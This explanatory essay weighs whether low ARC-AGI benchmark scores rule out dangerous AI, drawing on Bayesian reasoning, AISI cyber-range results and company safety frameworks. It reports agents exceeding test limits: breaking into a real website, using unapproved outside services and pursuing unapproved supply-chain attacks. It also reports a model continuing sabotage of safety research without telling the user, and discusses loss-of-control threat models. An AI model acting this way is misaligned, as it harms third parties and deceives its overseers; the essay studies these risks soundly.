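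Another difficulty with the criterion is that nobody can confirm it has been met. Designers might stop finding tasks that AI can't do because no such tasks exist, or because they have run out of ideas. One odd weakness could also keep a system from counting as AGI indefinitely, even if it could do most of the world's work.

### Why failing can prove more than passing

ARC Prize holds that a low score rules out AGI but a high score doesn't establish it. That may sound like a way of never losing an argument, but it can be perfectly logical. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows when. Applied to a high score, it is:

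P(general | high score) = P(high score | general) × P(general) ÷ P(high score)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a system is generally intelligent, given that it scored high.

A high score can be weak evidence that an AI system is generally intelligent, even when a low score on the same test is strong evidence that it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 systems are generally intelligent. If 95% of those score high, and half of the other 800 do too because they have practised on similar puzzles or specialize in them, then 190 general systems and 400 others score high. A system with a high score therefore has a 32% chance of being general (190 in 590), up from 20% before the test. Only 10 general systems score low, along with 400 others, so a system with a low score has about a 2% chance of being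 general (10 in 410).

The result depends on two numbers, as the table shows. In every row, the probability before the test is 20%.

| Situation | General systems that score high | Other systems that score high | P(general) after a high score | P(general) after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts rarely work | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |
| Shortcuts often work | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Shortcuts often work and the test conditions are poor | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |

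The first two rows show that practice and specialization make a high score far weaker evidence but hardly change the value of a low one. ARC-AGI-1 probably moved partway from the first row to the second as developers built specialized solvers and models learned the format. Neither a high nor a low score is strong evidence in the third row, where even a general system often fails the test, perhaps because the harness discards the system's plans after every move.

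The first step of the argument from low scores can hold even if a high score is weak evidence of general intelligence. If the test conditions are fair, a system that fails puzzles most people find easy probably isn't generally intelligent, even if many systems that pass aren't either.

### From a score to a distance

The question of how far away AGI is differs because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Here, if a high score would be weak evidence that AGI is near, that does count against a low score as evidence that it is far away. Before a test, a person's probability that AGI is near must equal the average of their probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise they could predict which way the test would change their mind on average.

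Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI within ten years. They give the leading models a 10% chance of passing a new test this year, and they regard a pass as weak evidence that would raise their 40% to 46%. The average works out only if a fail lowers it to about 39.3%:

0.10 × 46% + 0.90 × 39.3% ≈ 40%

The failure they expected should therefore change their estimate by less than one percentage point. Even if they took a pass as certain proof that AGI would arrive within ten years, a failure could lower the estimate only to about 33%.

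Suppose they say that low scores halved their estimate, from 40% to 20%, but that a pass would raise it only to 46%. Both can be true only if they thought beforehand that the models had about a 77% chance of passing. Few sceptics thought the chance was anywhere near that high. In 2024 Chollet doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, so for him another year of low scores would have been only mild evidence that AGI was far off.

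Each year of low ARC-AGI-1 scores surprised people who had expected larger LLMs to solve the benchmark without any new training method, and should have lowered their confidence that scale alone would lead to AGI soon.

Hardly anyone had reason for that kind of surprise when ARC-AGI-3 launched, because ARC Prize had designed the games to be hard for existing models. A pass on the first day was very unlikely whether AGI was five years away or fifty. Anyone who dismisses Astra's 99.9% as weak evidence that AGI is near can't also treat the scores below 1% five months earlier as strong evidence that it was far away.

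## Whether systems that fail the tests can still be dangerous

The third step of the argument from low scores assumes that only AGI could cause a catastrophe. If a system short of AGI could cause one, a low ARC score would be much less reassuring, even if sceptics were right about what it proved. By late 2026 people could check this assumption more directly, because some models had been tested on both the ARC-AGI-3 games and breaking into computer networks.

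### Automating science without AGI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could transform the world without AGI. He used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He expected developers to build many different systems, each with its own customers and revenue, until some set of them could do the whole job. He thought this would be enough to make the present century the most important in history.

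His reasoning comes from economics. In standard models of growth, new ideas make an economy richer, but only people can come up with ideas, and the number of people grows slowly. If machines could also come up with ideas, the economy could spend its extra wealth on more machines, which would find more ideas and create more wealth. The models then predict that growth speeds up without limit, which economists call an economic singularity. This loop depends on what the machines produce, not on how efficiently they learned to produce it.

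In a June 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion started by a user called toby, a commenter contrasted this idea with ARC Prize's definition of AGI. ARC Prize had labelled the economic definition "Consensus but wrong" on its website. The commenter objected to "wrong" because an AI researcher and a funder worried about existential risk can reasonably care about different things. The funder needs to know whether AI could complete the loop of ideas and wealth. To dismiss the danger, a sceptic would have to argue that only something like intelligence as Chollet defines it could complete the loop, which the commenter considered a testable hypothesis.

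Another participant replied that automating innovation sounded closer to Chollet's definition of AGI than to the economic one. This objection is serious because discoveries are new by definition, and a system that only repeats familiar patterns seems unlikely to make them. JWS, who was then planning the essay discussed earlier, thought science was probably the last thing machines could automate, because scientists have to form beliefs about the world, revise them and sometimes replace them with radically different ones. JWS suspected that automating AI research was so hard that anyone who managed it would already have built AGI.

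JWS also drew on the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch, who argue that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. JWS concluded that nobody could automate it either. Byrnes asked whether this meant that a future AGI would be unable to do science. JWS said it didn't, since a digital copy of a human scientist could do science, but JWS wouldn't call that automation. This part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as automation, and the risks from machine scientists would be the same either way.

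### A proof from a model that scored 7.8%

Two years later, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI mentioned the proof in its July 2026 article about the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that any network of points joined by lines has a set of closed loops such that every line lies on exactly two of them, as long as removing a single line never splits the network into separate pieces.

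A cube is an easy example, with its corners as the points and its 12 edges as the lines. Each edge borders exactly two faces, so the outlines of the six faces are the required loops. The hard part was proving that suitable loops exist in every such network, including ones with no obvious faces.

GPT-5.6 Sol can't have retrieved this proof from memory, because nobody had found one. At about the same time, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the harness. Innovation does require handling novelty, as the participant said, but a problem can be novel in more than one way. A mathematician working on the conjecture knows the rules and what would count as success, and can draw on decades of related work, whereas a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game starts without any of these. Sol handled the first kind of novelty much better than the second.

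One proof falls far short of PASTA, which would have to do every part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's abilities and risks, describes several gaps. Sol was better than earlier models at finding faults in AI experiments that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but it found only some of them. When OpenAI asked it to improve small language models, it often relied on a narrow set of strategies. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

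Alberto reports that OpenAI also said at the launch that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Sol could evidently do substantial parts of AI research, but not all of it. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining parts require the ability that the games test, so the commenter's hypothesis is still open.

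### Who has to do the adapting

The dangers people associate with AI differ in how capable the AI must be. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Another is an accident, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) causes damage that nobody wanted. The third is loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own goals and people can't stop it.

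Loss of control is the danger that depends most on an AI's ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. An AI working against people would face opponents who change their defences, shut down its computers and watch for its next move. Its developers are unlikely to have trained it for that situation, and nobody would be there to correct its mistakes. If it handles new situations as poorly as a low ARC-AGI-3 score suggests, people have a good chance of stopping it.

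Misuse requires much less of the model, because the person can do the adapting. A criminal can choose the target, notice when the model has made a mistake, and run it again. The model only has to supply skills the criminal lacks, and Chollet has always agreed that LLMs have many skills.

Poor adaptation can itself cause accidents. For example, an agent that misunderstands an unfamiliar website may take the wrong action. A low score is therefore a reason to worry more about accidents, though it offers some reassurance about loss of control and very little about misuse.

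### Attacks by models that could barely play the games

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from separate tasks that would normally require a computer security expert and from simulations of a whole company network. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Another, Zero Energy, has much stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

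| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Expert-level tasks | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 85% | 2 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 95% | 7 of 10 attempts | Never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the expert-level tasks and The Last Ones come from OpenAI's system card, while AISI announced the Zero Energy results in December. Each expert-level score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Sol's lead on those tasks could be due to chance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives GPT-5.5 a slightly better result on The Last Ones, 3 of 10.

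Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 the next month. Mythos Preview is missing from the table because ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for it.

The top row shows that a low score does not rule out dangerous abilities. GPT-5.5 failed at almost everything in the games but could sometimes carry out an entire attack on a simulated company. It also completed all six of the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. For one of these tasks, AISI had to lift its usual limit on how much text the model could produce.

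In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. That spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well above that trend, while the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1%. Someone following only the ARC results would have missed one of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had ever seen.

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker may not care which victim they hit. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into each of ten similar networks, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting into at least one. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, averages scores over all the games and deducts points for wasted moves.

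AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. Real networks are usually larger and more complicated, and some have people watching for intruders. The results are good evidence that a system that scores low on ARC-AGI could help a criminal, but they don't show that it could disable a large, well-defended network such as a bank's.

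The concern also extends to biology. According to OpenAI's system card, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people with biological work, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio also found important weaknesses in the model's judgment. As with the cyber results, the person using the model could make up for some of these.

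Companies can monitor the people who use their models and block dangerous requests, but this protection may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download performed about as well on security tasks as leading commercial models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't take it back. AISI did not know whether these models would match the jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, people will be able to use those abilities without any company monitoring them, whatever the models score on ARC.

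### The network that fell only to high scorers

Sceptics can point to the last column of the table. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Both models had also come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter.

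The way they succeeded also supports the sceptics. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. It closely resembles what a player has to do in an ARC-AGI-3 game, and what Astra did there. An attacker may have to work out something new to break into a well-defended network, while familiar methods work against a weak one. If so, Sol's failure at the games was a fair sign that it would also fail on the hardened range.

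The security company Irregular, a second evaluator, found a more gradual difference between the models. Its tests require models to find flaws in real software and hardware that the products' makers don't know about.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol's success rate on the first three levels was between about a fifth and a half of Astra's, but its ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness was only an eighth of Astra's. Anyone who used the ARC scores to compare the two models as attackers would have underestimated Sol. Sol also had real successes, which according to OpenAI's system card included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system.

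The pattern in the AISI table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from three models that one company released in succession. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so their security results would also rise with their mathematics or programming scores. Three models are too few to show whether Astra beat Zero Energy because it adapts well, knows more about computer security, or both.

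A good ARC score alone doesn't make a system dangerous, since the small specialized networks that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can't attack anything. GPT-5.5 shows that a system doesn't need a good score to attack a weakly defended network. It may need one to attack a well-defended network. Finding out would require testing models that are strong in security but still poor at unfamiliar games.

AISI's result also has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization, but still told organizations to reassess their risks.

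Even if a low ARC-AGI-3 score correctly indicated that Sol would fail against strong defences, that reassurance lasted less than eight weeks, until OpenAI released Astra.

### Agents that misread where they are

ARC Prize has itself argued that agents that do badly in the games may cause trouble elsewhere. In its May 2026 study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that agents at work will meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools that nobody has described to them. It expected them to fail there in the same ways as in the games, for example by mistaking a new situation for one they already know.

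OpenAI (2026) reports a similar case in one of Irregular's tests that summer. Irregular asked a model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. The target's made-up name was also the address of a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The people who set up the test made the first mistakes, but the model also failed to notice that its situation differed from what it had been told.

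In July, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the limits of an AISI test in which it was allowed to use the internet. While looking for a way into a simulated network, it twice used real outside services in ways AISI had not approved. AISI thought one possible cause was that it had never told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed.

Sol's two actions were among 19 that AISI found in those tests, and models from another company took the other 17. AISI described the agents' behaviour as sustained and aimed at real people and organisations. In October, AISI examined why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unapproved attack through a software supplier. The tests had run for three days before AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

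None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they show that the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what people give it access to and how often they use it. An agent that does something harmful in one task out of 100,000 will do so about ten times a day if people give it a million tasks a day. That number grows as more people use the agent, even if it never gets better at unfamiliar problems.

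Better scores will not necessarily make agents safer. OpenAI found that in programming tasks GPT-5.6 rarely did things the user had not asked for, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. An agent that understands its surroundings better should make fewer honest mistakes, but it also has more ways to get around a limit if it is inclined to ignore one.

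### Whether low scorers could escape control

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol give some support to the idea that a low scorer is unlikely to escape people's control. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found no confirmed cases of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In a separate test, AISI placed Sol partway through work where sabotage had already begun, and Sol continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. It often did not tell the user about this, although its reasoning showed what it was doing.

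Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol often misunderstood the tests it was taking. In one assessment, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would have to understand what they were looking for, and Sol's difficulty with this resembles its difficulty working out what counts as winning a game. The resemblance is only suggestive, because nobody has measured whether models that do better on ARC-AGI-3 also guess the purpose of such tests more accurately.

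Some ways of losing control wouldn't require an adaptable AI. A collection like PASTA could be one of the combinations of unintelligent systems that JWS feared. If companies and governments came to depend on it for research and decisions, they might find it hard to take back control even if no single part of it could learn a new game. This scenario is more speculative than the cyber results, but it means low scores don't rule out the third kind of harm either. As Byrnes argued, we can infer little from today's low scores about the more adaptable systems that may come later.

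### What the companies' safety rules measure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards, covers three areas: computer security, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach one of two thresholds, High or the more serious Critical. The system card lists OpenAI's tests for security and self-improvement. They involve finding flaws in software, repairing failed experiments and training small models, and none is an abstraction test like ARC.

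By these standards, models that scored low on the tests were already hazardous. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High in computer security. It also rated Sol High for biological and chemical risks, but not for self-improvement.

The definitions help explain why they could reach High. A model can be High in security if it removes obstacles to scaling up known kinds of attack. It can be Critical if it devises "novel strategies" against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The biological thresholds are similar. High means helping people without training to produce known threats, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a new one. OpenAI's rules therefore treat inventing new kinds of attack as more serious than spreading existing ones, but they still require safeguards against existing ones.

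The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also defined its thresholds by particular dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research), not by abstraction tests.

OpenAI publishes ARC scores as achievements. When it launched Astra, it listed the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to its 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Only the ExploitBench result bears directly on whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

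The direct tests also gave a warning before ARC Prize published Astra's score, which it did only when the model came out. While Astra was still an "upcoming model", OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level because the model's preliminary security evaluation results were so strong.
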